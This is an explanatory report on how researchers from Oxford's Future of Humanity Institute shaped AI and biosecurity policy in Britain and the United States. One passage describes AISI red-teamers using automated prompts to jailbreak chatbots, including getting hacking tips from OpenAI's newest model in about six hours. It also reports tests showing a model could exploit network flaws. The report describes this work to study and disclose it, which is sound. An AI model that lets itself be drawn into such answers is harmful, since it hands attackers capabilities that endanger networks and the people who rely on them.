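In 2014 the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by FHI's Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on managing existential risk from new technologies. People from FHI later spoke to Parliament, took temporary posts in government and helped write a national plan for extreme risks. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the plan, became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

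### Evidence and secondments

Sandberg names eight people Parliament invited to present: Nick Bostrom, Ord, Allan Dafoe, Gregory Lewis, Cassidy Nelson, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen. He calls them all FHI staff, though the term fits Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, only loosely. Osborne and Cohen appeared together before the House of Commons science committee in January 2023, where Cohen told the MPs that an AI system more capable than people could kill everyone.

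An invitation to testify before a parliamentary committee is weak evidence of influence. A committee may hear dozens of witnesses in one inquiry, and the government has to answer its recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. FHI's ideas also reached Parliament through other researchers. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to an inquiry into how the government plans for risks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defined existential risk in almost the same words as Bostrom had in 2013.

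Secondments may have mattered more, because a researcher inside a department can comment on a policy while officials are still writing it. Sandberg reports that several junior researchers went on secondment to advise the government on technology, but he names none of them. Markus Anderljung's secondment to the Cabinet Office is the only one with a clear public record, and it may have started after GovAI left FHI. Nelson's work with the government on COVID-19 may not have been a formal secondment. It is hard to judge how much these people achieved, because officials rarely disclose who suggested what.

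### *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report with eleven authors, set out what Britain should do within twelve months about "extreme risks", meaning global threats that could kill a large part or all of humanity. It focused on biosecurity and AI because policymakers already paid more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons.

| Author | Position in June 2021 | Part of the report |
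|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Senior research fellow, FHI | Lead author |
| Angus Mercer | Chief executive, Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Lead author |
| Sophie Dannreuther | Director, CLTR | Lead author |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of biosecurity, FHI; CLTR board member | Biosecurity |
| Gregory Lewis | Acting co-lead of biosecurity, FHI | Biosecurity |
| Piers Millett | Senior research fellow, FHI | Biosecurity |
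| Jess Whittlestone | Senior research fellow, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | AI |
| Jade Leung | Governance and policy adviser, OpenAI; CLTR board member | AI |
| Markus Anderljung | Project manager, GovAI, then still part of FHI | AI |
| Sam Hilton | Research affiliate, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Risk management |
| Haydn Belfield | Research associate, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Research funding |

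Five of the eleven were at FHI, and Leung had worked there before she joined OpenAI. FHI supplied the whole biosecurity section.

CLTR, which published the report, contributed knowledge of government that FHI largely lacked. Its co-founder Mercer, a lawyer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches there, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. They wanted to connect policymakers with academics who study long-term problems, which made FHI a natural partner. But CLTR did not grow out of FHI as GovAI did. Nelson later joined CLTR to work on biosecurity, but its AI policy staff came by other routes. Whittlestone, from Cambridge, is now senior adviser on AI policy, and Hamish Hobbs is director of AI policy, according to GovAI.

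The authors' main evidence was the government's failure to foresee COVID-19. Its latest National Risk Register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Its plan for a flu pandemic made no provision for a lockdown. Ord and colleagues thought officials were fairly good at identifying risks, but that nobody had to answer for preparing for the worst ones. They recommended "three lines of defence", a structure common in industry that FHI had proposed for government in a separate paper:

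1. Units of two to six civil servants, inside the relevant departments, would look after particular extreme risks from day to day.
2. An Office of Risk Management, under a chief risk officer, would assign each risk to a minister and check that the minister's plans were good enough.
3. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, accountable to Parliament, would audit the government's work and look for risks that no department owned.

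This proposal and an update of the government's risk assessment would together have cost about £8.3 million a year. One objection is that a separate risk office becomes isolated and busy departments ignore it. The report argued that accountability was a bigger problem than coordination, and its plan included an oversight committee to connect the three levels. Axios took the headline of its 2021 article, *The world needs a chief risk officer*, from the proposal and recommended the report to leaders around the world.

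On biosecurity, the authors wanted one body to prepare for every kind of biological threat, a council to bring scientists and security officials together, and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They also proposed a £3 million prize for software that could pick out an unknown germ from all the genetic material in a patient's sample. On AI, they wanted the government to track progress, hire more technical experts and keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They also wanted free computing power for researchers working on safety or socially useful applications. The annual costs they gave add up to about £53 million, of which £35 million was for computing.

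### What the government did with it

Some of the policies that followed the report would have happened anyway, so their timing alone doesn't make them successes for the report. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Mercer acknowledged when the report came out that the government had already promised an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review. An outside review of the national risk assessment was also under way.

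In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called for a national centre for biosecurity, and in March 2021 the government declined to commit to one. Three months later, FHI's biosecurity researchers asked for much the same thing, although they said the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job instead.

Later government policies show a mixed result:

| Proposal in 2021 | What the government did | Result |
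|---|---|---|
| Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council | Announced a council of that name in its Biological Security Strategy, June 2023 | Adopted |
| Make one body responsible for biological threats | Gave one minister oversight, but left the work with several departments | Changed |
| Screen all DNA orders | Issued voluntary guidance, October 2024 | Weakened |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | Created a Head of Resilience in its Resilience Framework, December 2022 | Weakened |
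| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Promised in June 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, whether or not the systems used AI | Changed |
| Provide computing power for safety and socially useful research | Funded a shared AI Research Resource for research in general, 2023 | Changed |
| Revise the definition of autonomous weapons | Told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that it would not adopt an official one | Rejected |
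| Lower the Treasury's discount rate | Kept the standard 3.5% rate in its 2022 guidance | Rejected |

The discount rate determines how much less a benefit counts because it comes later. At 3.5% a year, a benefit worth £100 in thirty years counts as about £36 today. The authors objected to the part of the rate that discounts benefits merely because they come later. The government ignored this proposal, which was probably the one closest to FHI's philosophical work.

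The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the best evidence that the report had an effect. The government had not promised such a council before June 2021, and it used the name the report had proposed. But the proposal was modelled on an existing council for synthetic biology, so officials could have arrived at both the idea and the name without the report.

In December 2021, six months after *Future Proof*, a House of Lords committee recommended creating a government chief risk officer. Such posts are common in business, so the idea may not have come from FHI. Two months later Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) made the case again in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, this time for the strategy the government was preparing. They also wanted chief risk officers from different countries to meet every year. The government settled on a Head of Resilience instead, whose job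 was to encourage good practice and set standards. The role left out what Ord and colleagues cared about most, which was assigning risks to ministers and holding them to account.

Sandberg notes that the Paymaster General mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech and that the prime minister quoted Ord's *The Precipice* at the United Nations, but neither reference committed the government to anything.

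In 2023 the government founded what is now AISI, which has £360 million of public money behind it and is the government's largest investment in AI safety. *Future Proof* had identified the government's lack of technical expertise in AI, but its nearest proposal was £600,000 a year to monitor progress in the field. Between the report and the institute's founding, ChatGPT came out, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Those events probably explain the institute better than a two-year-old report does.

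### Jade Leung in government

Leung earned a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford and was GovAI's head of research and partnerships while it was part of FHI. She then moved to OpenAI, where she became governance lead, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She later became AISI's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 Keir Starmer also made her his adviser on AI.

Jade Leung's job as the prime minister's AI adviser was to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. She reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, and split her time between Downing Street and AISI. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reports that she replaced the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. As an adviser, she could influence decisions but not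 make them. She had more direct control at AISI because she helped build its research teams and programme of work.

Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), although GovAI's team page still lists them. She became vice-chair of AISI, security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce and a part-time visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. On 22 October, Downing Street was still looking for a new AI adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

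Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, launched in July 2026 to put AI at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, runs it, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott was the first director of AISI, where he and Leung were colleagues, and Leung now advises him.

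When she stepped down, AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with building up AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Two of these three achievements concern diplomacy and economic growth, so her work went well beyond the extreme risks she had written about in 2021.

She is also the clearest example of an FHI alumnus with influence inside the British government, though FHI can't take all the credit. Her last employer before AISI was OpenAI, and her experience there was probably at least as useful as her time at FHI for testing leading AI companies' models.

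### What AISI does

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tests leading models before their release, tells officials what it finds, and has given out more than £15 million in research grants. It had about 100 employees in the spring of 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes how one team tries to get models to give dangerous answers, sometimes with a program that sends thousands of automatically generated prompts. The team needed about six hours to make OpenAI's newest chatbot give hacking tips. It tells the company what worked so that the company can strengthen the model. By the time of the report, the team had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested.

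AISI's best-known evaluation took place in April 2026, while Leung was still chief technology officer. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Six days after the announcement, it published results showing that Mythos could exploit these flaws. Until then, the public had relied mainly on the claims of Anthropic, which had commercial reasons to describe its model as extraordinarily powerful.

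The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other governments wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But AISI tests models under agreements with AI companies and has no power to stop a release. If Anthropic had refused access to Mythos, AISI could have said very little about it.

Withholding a model also keeps similar abilities from the public only for a limited time. In another 2026 study, the AI Security Institute compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If Mythos followed the same pattern, people could download something similar before the end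 of 2026.

### AISI's other staff and ARIA

Leung is the only FHI alumnus whose work at AISI is confirmed. Other staff may include former FHI research scholars or doctoral students, but AISI recruited mainly from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in June 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. FHI's influence on AISI therefore depends heavily on one senior person, Leung.

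David Dalrymple became one of the first programme directors at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund ambitious science. There he started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million AI safety programme. He has listed FHI among his past affiliations without saying what post he held, so he may not strictly count as an alumnus.

Dalrymple wanted AI systems to come with something like an engineer's guarantee. For a system that helps run an electricity grid, experts first write a mathematical model of the grid and define precisely what the system must avoid, such as a blackout above a certain size. The AI system then proposes how to run the grid and proves that, in the model, its plan keeps the chance of such a blackout below an agreed limit. A simpler program checks the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI system or understand how it works. But the proof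 guarantees little if the model leaves out something important. The method is therefore more promising for power grids than for chatbots, which deal with almost anything people ask.

*Future Proof* had suggested ARIA as a possible funder of AI safety research, and named new ways to verify AI systems as one of four priorities. Dalrymple's programme matches both suggestions. But ARIA's programme directors choose their own topics with little direction from ministers, and Dalrymple had worked on this approach for years, so it would be hard to argue that the report caused the programme.

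### One network's view of risk?

In September 2023, Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people linked to effective altruism had helped shift the Sunak government's focus towards the most extreme risks of AI. Critics feared that this would distract ministers from existing harms, such as biased decisions about jobs or benefits. The following month, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak, in which they called his AI safety summit a missed opportunity and complained that he had shut out the workers and communities AI would affect most.

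The government replied that the summit was deliberately narrow because other bodies were already dealing with AI's everyday harms. Sunak has also said that companies can't "mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should check whether their AI is safe. That is a good argument for having AISI, but it does not address the complaint about who chooses what AISI tests.

The critics are right that the network exists. Leung and Nelson were on CLTR's board when they contributed to the report it published. Clifford interviewed three people behind the report for his podcast in June 2021, according to the episode notes for *Future Proof*. He later helped organise Sunak's summit, chaired ARIA and advised Starmer. Leung succeeded him as Starmer's adviser. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak, then joined Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and is now one of AISI's two directors.

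But some of these links are weak. An interview shows that Clifford found the authors interesting, but it doesn't show that they changed his mind. De Zoete joined the Oxford group after leaving Downing Street, so his membership can't explain the advice he gave there. The government also rejected or weakened much of *Future Proof*, which suggests that the network could not simply dictate policy.

The critics have a better argument about AISI's choice of subjects. In February 2025 the Labour government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This excluded some of the harms the critics cared about. But ministers stressed crime and national security when they announced the change, which suggests that FHI's old concerns about human extinction were not the main reason for it.

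AISI's findings are also easier to check than its priorities. If its testers report a way past a model's safeguards, the company concerned can try it, and the result doesn't depend on where the testers used to work. Forecasts of what future systems will do are harder to test, so the backgrounds of the people who advise ministers on them matter more.

At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made such a forecast to a committee of MPs, warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways nobody could be sure of controlling. AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July, according to press comment collected in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He now announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's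 presidency of the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Burnham's warning came twelve years after Bostrom made self-improving AI central to *Superintelligence*, but its immediate causes were a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, conversations with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a briefing letter from AISI. Leung had given up her full-time posts two months before. AISI's directors sent the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and neither is known to have worked at FHI.

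## Policy bodies in Washington

FHI had no office in the United States, so its people reached American policymakers mainly through other organisations. The most important was CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that Jason Matheny, a former FHI research associate, founded in 2019. Carrick Flynn, Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot, who all had ties to FHI's AI governance programme, worked there in its early years. Acharya's first job after the Research Scholars Programme was also at CSET.

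In the table, a dash marks a person whose present post is unclear.

| Person | Tie to FHI | Work in American policy | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Research associate, 2009–2010 | Intelligence research, CSET, the White House | President of RAND (May 2026) |
| Carrick Flynn | Staff, AI governance programme | CSET; candidate for Congress in 2022 | – |
| Helen Toner | Research affiliate of the AI governance programme | CSET | Interim executive director of CSET (autumn 2026) |
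| Remco Zwetsloot | Research affiliate of the AI governance programme | CSET, then the Horizon Institute | Executive director of the Horizon Institute (October 2023) |
| Jeffrey Ding | Researcher in the AI governance programme | Testimony on China | Assistant professor at George Washington University (autumn 2026) |
| Paul Christiano | Research associate | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 | – |

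### Matheny's tie to FHI

Matheny rose higher in American government than anyone else with a tie to FHI, but his tie was slight. FHI dated it to 2009–2010 in a notice about a later visit. The notice and FHI's old alumni page both list him as a research associate, though at least one online biography lists him as FHI's director of research. He joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) in 2009, according to the office that oversees America's intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2015). IARPA pays for risky research that might help those agencies. If both dates are right, he was working for the American government while still an FHI associate.

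*'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile of Matheny by his current employer, RAND, traces his interest in catastrophes to his time working on HIV prevention in India, when he heard that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube. He looked for research on the dangers of biotechnology and kept finding the name of Andrew Marshall, who ran a Pentagon office that studied long-term threats. Matheny emailed Marshall, who invited him to meet in Washington. The profile does not mention FHI.

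*Reducing the risk of human extinction* (Matheny, 2007) argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because all future lives depend on it. As an example, it estimated the cost-effectiveness of stopping a large asteroid. *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008) discussed the subject on the eve of the Large Hadron Collider's first test, which some people feared would create a black hole. Matheny had therefore published on extinction, once with a member of FHI's staff, before he became an associate. Bostrom had made a similar argument about future lives in 2003, before FHI existed, and Matheny may have got it from him.

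The argument also explains an odd remark in the RAND profile. Matheny hopes people will remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". A reduction of that size, one chance in ten billion, would save less than one life on average if only the eight billion or so people alive today count. But Bostrom supposed in a 2013 paper that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which comes to 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. On that assumption, the same reduction would save a million lives on average. Critics object that such large numbers can be used to justify almost anything.

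### IARPA, the White House and RAND

At IARPA, Matheny ran a forecasting tournament in which tens of thousands of ordinary people predicted world events. ODNI credits the programme with making geopolitical forecasts more than 50% more accurate. The winning team popularised the term "superforecasters". In an example of Washington influencing FHI's successors, Righetti of GovAI later had five superforecasters review his estimates of the risk of bioterrorism.

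Matheny directed IARPA from August 2015 until 2018, according to Statecraft, which interviewed him about forecasting. During those years he visited FHI to discuss biosecurity, AI safety and policy on existential risk. In its notice, FHI said it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". This is the best evidence that FHI gained access to the American government through him, but the notice doesn't describe the advice, and it is unclear whether IARPA used any of it.

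In 2018 Congress appointed Jason Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He then founded CSET with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly three times what the same funder had offered FHI in 2018. He joined the Biden White House in 2021. He led policy on technology and national security there, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his testimony to a House committee. RAND (2022) announced that he would become its president on 5 July that year, and he was still president and chief executive in May 2026 (RAND, 2026).

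RAND now does a lot of work on subjects that FHI studied early. In *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, RAND lists research on AI and biological weapons, protecting AI systems from theft, and "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Donors fund much of this research. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at FHI, is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, according to GovAI. He argued in the report that many uses of very capable AI don't require a system with its own goals, and that a collection of narrower AI services might bring most of the benefits with less risk. Sandberg thinks the report anticipated many later developments in AI.

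Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed new export controls and a "key executive action" he expected from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That month, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Matheny had an interest in presenting RAND's work as influential, but he was speaking to colleagues who could judge the claim.

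FHI deserves little credit for Matheny's career, which would very likely have been much the same without it. He shared its concerns before he became an associate, found his own way into national security, and was probably never on its payroll. His case does show that FHI attracted a capable person with these interests when very few institutions took them seriously, and FHI may have gained more from the connection than he did.

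### From FHI's governance programme to CSET

Flynn came to FHI with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for what Bostrom, quoted by Sandberg, calls "the lowest-level office tasks". He later worked in the AI governance programme, co-wrote the windfall clause paper and then helped to set up CSET. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon, and a political group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. The money made Flynn well known, but it let opponents present him as the candidate of a rich outsider. He lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas by a wide margin.

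Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she had any formal tie to FHI. She then lived in Beijing and studied China's AI industry as a research affiliate of FHI's governance programme. She joined CSET in 2019 as director of strategy. She was also on OpenAI's board from 2021 until shortly after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, where Dafoe had taught, and an affiliate of FHI's programme. In a 2019 article, he and Dafoe argued that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and so overlook the dangers that can arise when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if AI made it easier to find another country's nuclear missiles, governments might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though every system worked as intended and nobody had misused one. At CSET, Zwetsloot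 studied how immigration rules affect America's supply of AI researchers.

Of these three, only Flynn was on FHI's staff, so he is strictly the only alumnus. Their work on AI governance prepared them well for CSET, and their path to Washington was more direct than Matheny's. But Open Philanthropy funded both FHI and CSET and had employed Toner, so it could have brought some of the same people together without FHI.

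### Ding's report on China

Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* at FHI in March 2018, eight months after the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. He chose statistics to represent four parts of a country's potential in AI (hardware, data, research and commercial activity) and combined them into an index. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data. The index describes the situation in 2018, and it is crude, since other statistics or weights would give different scores. It was still more useful than general claims that China was winning, because readers could see where Ding thought China was behind.

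In the report, Ding also disputed the idea that Beijing directs everything. He argued that China's ministries, local governments and technology companies have their own interests, and that some of them were developing AI well before the national plan. He found that Chinese researchers and companies were discussing the ethics and safety of AI, which many Western commentators had assumed they ignored.

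In June 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it. He said that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI and that America kept important structural advantages. The testimony shows that policymakers drew on his expertise, but it is hard to find a policy that changed because of it. In 2021 the commission on which Matheny served warned that America was not prepared to compete with China in AI. A country can be both ahead and badly prepared, but Washington mostly took up the warning rather than Ding's reassurance.

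In late 2018 Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding published an article in *Foreign Affairs* that criticised treating AI as an arms race in which one country's gain must be the other's loss. American policy has since moved the other way, notably with export controls on advanced chips. People with ties to FHI have disagreed about this shift, because some of them came to see the controls as a way to make AI safer.

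Ding later became an academic in Washington. In a 2024 book he argued that great powers gain most from a new technology by spreading it through their economies, and that inventing it first matters less.

### Christiano and the American testing institute

On 16 April 2024, the day FHI closed, the Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His job, the closest American parallel to Leung's at AISI, was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, particularly for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks.

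Christiano had been a research associate at FHI, but that had little to do with his government job. His reputation came from his work on human preferences at OpenAI and from the Alignment Research Center, which he founded in 2021. A team there, which later became METR, tested whether AI models could act on their own. That work was much closer to his government job than anything he is known to have done for FHI.

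In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation, though the centre kept the task of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is unclear how long Christiano stayed.

### Fellows in Congress

Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 to bring people with technical knowledge into government. Horizon pays the salaries of fellows who work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

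In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network's interest in extinction would distract lawmakers from problems such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that the network would promote compulsory licences for advanced AI, which only a few large companies could get. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought that fellows shouldn't work on any issue in which their funders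 have an interest.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that its grant to OpenAI was not an investment. The spokesman also argued that licensing would mainly burden rich companies, because smaller ones don't build systems as dangerous. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and CSET both told Politico that donors did not control their research.

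Some of these answers are better than others. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it said they didn't need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. But Fortune (2023) overstated the case when it summarised the affair as "covertly wielding influence", since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

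Politico's clearest example of someone promoting a specific policy was Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher rather than a fellow, who had worked with Matheny in the White House. He wrote a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it wasn't final. Despite this access to staff, licensing of this kind never became law.

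Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few technical experts of its own. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. For now, they seem to lead to permanent careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, and applicants probably already want a career in policy.

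The Washington Examiner later criticised Horizon on different grounds, pointing to fellows who had worked on export controls and to one in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked if the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said that host offices decide what fellows do. By then it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call the programme partisan, though people in both parties can share the same view of AI risk. The newer criticism is also hard to reconcile with the fear that Horizon serves the technology industry, because limits on chip exports reduce American chipmakers' sales.

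## The biosecurity team

FHI's biosecurity team was much smaller than its AI governance team, and its members left one by one. Cassidy Nelson went to CLTR, the London think tank that published *Future Proof*. Piers Millett went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops standards and tools for safer biology. Andrew Snyder-Beattie went to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), FHI's largest funder. Their work still overlaps, most clearly on checking orders for synthetic DNA, which became partly compulsory in the United States in 2026.

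### Why the team worried more about people than nature

The team concentrated on diseases that people might create or release, because its members thought natural hazards were very unlikely to end humanity. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and the Oxford biologist Mike Bonsall put a limit on the natural risk. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of surviving that long would have been

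(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006,

or less than one in a million. The true yearly risk is therefore almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance of surviving would have been about 10%, so the risk is probably lower than that too. An obvious objection is that if our ancestors had died out, nobody would be here to do the sum. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors considered this bias and thought it unlikely to change the result much. But the method can't limit risks our ancestors never faced, such as engineered diseases.

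Two years earlier, Millett and Snyder-Beattie had argued that human action accounts for most of the risk of a biological catastrophe (Conn, 2017, *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*). In a second paper they compared the cost of preventing extinction with the cost of preventing smaller disasters. They divided a programme's cost by the life-years it could expect to save, which depend on the disaster's likelihood, the life-years it would destroy and how far the programme reduces the risk. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, they concluded that preventing extinction can be more cost-effective even on conservative estimates. This conclusion depends, like Matheny's 2007 argument, on counting the lives of people who would otherwise never be born, and the probabilities behind it are largely guesswork.

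The third paper, by Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, is useful even to readers who reject that argument. It proposed that funders of dangerous experiments should include the expected cost of an accident in the price, for example by making laboratories insure against it. If an experiment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £10 billion of damage, its budget would include another £1 million. Laboratories would then have a reason to choose safer experiments.

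### Treaties, secrets and traces

Snyder-Beattie represented FHI at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva in December 2017. The treaty bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, so it relies heavily on meetings and national reports. Millett knew it far better than anyone else at FHI. He had worked for the convention for more than a decade and had been deputy head of its support unit, according to the World Economic Forum's *Piers Millett*. He already had this knowledge of diplomacy when FHI hired him.

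The team's researchers also consulted with national bodies, including the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Biosecurity Research Group*. This may explain why *Future Proof* modelled its biosecurity council on one for synthetic biology. FHI researchers also directed safety and security for iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, where they could reach future biologists who did not yet have their own laboratories.

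Much of the team's research concerned information hazards, which are true information whose spread can cause harm. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later led the team with Nelson, wrote a 2019 paper on them with Millett, Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. They argued that security rules in biology were designed to guard physical samples and work poorly for knowledge. They advised researchers to consider the danger before starting an experiment, compare how much the result would help defenders and attackers, and publish it in the way that most favours defenders.

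This advice is sensible but hard to apply. Scientists can't check findings they aren't allowed to see, and secrecy may delay a vaccine. Scientists are also poorly placed to judge whether to publish their own discoveries, since they build their careers by publishing.

Sandberg and Nelson studied who would be most likely to carry out an attack. In their 2020 model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and more capable attackers are more likely to complete each one. In an invented example with ten steps, an expert with a 90% chance at each step completes all ten about 35% of the time, while an amateur with a 50% chance at each step does so about 0.1% of the time. The expert would be the greater worry even if there were a hundred amateurs for every expert. If technology cut the ten steps to two, the chances would rise to 81% and 25%, and the hundred amateurs would be more dangerous.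 The practical lesson is to keep at least one step difficult for everyone.

Another way to deter attackers is to make it harder for them to stay anonymous. Lewis led a 2020 paper on tracing engineered organisms to the laboratory that designed them, with Nelson, Millett, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe among his co-authors. Designers have habits, so a program trained on designs from known laboratories can suggest which one probably made a new design. A match is a lead for investigators rather than proof, and the method works poorly for a laboratory that has never published anything. The method could also clear an innocent country of suspicion, which might matter a great deal in a crisis.

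### The pandemic

In early 2020, Sandberg recalls, the team noticed the coronavirus outbreak and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. That year, Nelson and Lewis (2020) warned the government in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* against preparing only for another natural pandemic, because Britain was also vulnerable to accidents and deliberate attacks. They had also contributed, with Bonsall and other colleagues, to *UK Government’s approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, evidence for an inquiry by Parliament's national security committee. The committee may have taken its idea for a national centre for biosecurity partly from FHI, though it heard from many other witnesses.

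Lewis and David Manheim later compiled a list of 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which people accidentally or deliberately exposed themselves or others to highly dangerous germs. The list showed that laboratory accidents were common enough to deserve better records, though it could not establish where COVID-19 came from.

The best-known COVID-19 research affiliated with FHI came mostly from outside the biosecurity team. Jan Brauner and Mrinank Sharma, both doctoral students at Oxford, and Jan Kulveit wrote *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* with 16 others, and *Science* published it in print in 2021. To find out which government measures had slowed the first wave, Brauner and colleagues recorded when 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, introduced each measure between January and May 2020.

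Their model starts with R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Each measure cuts R by a fixed percentage, so the effects multiply:

R = R₀ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

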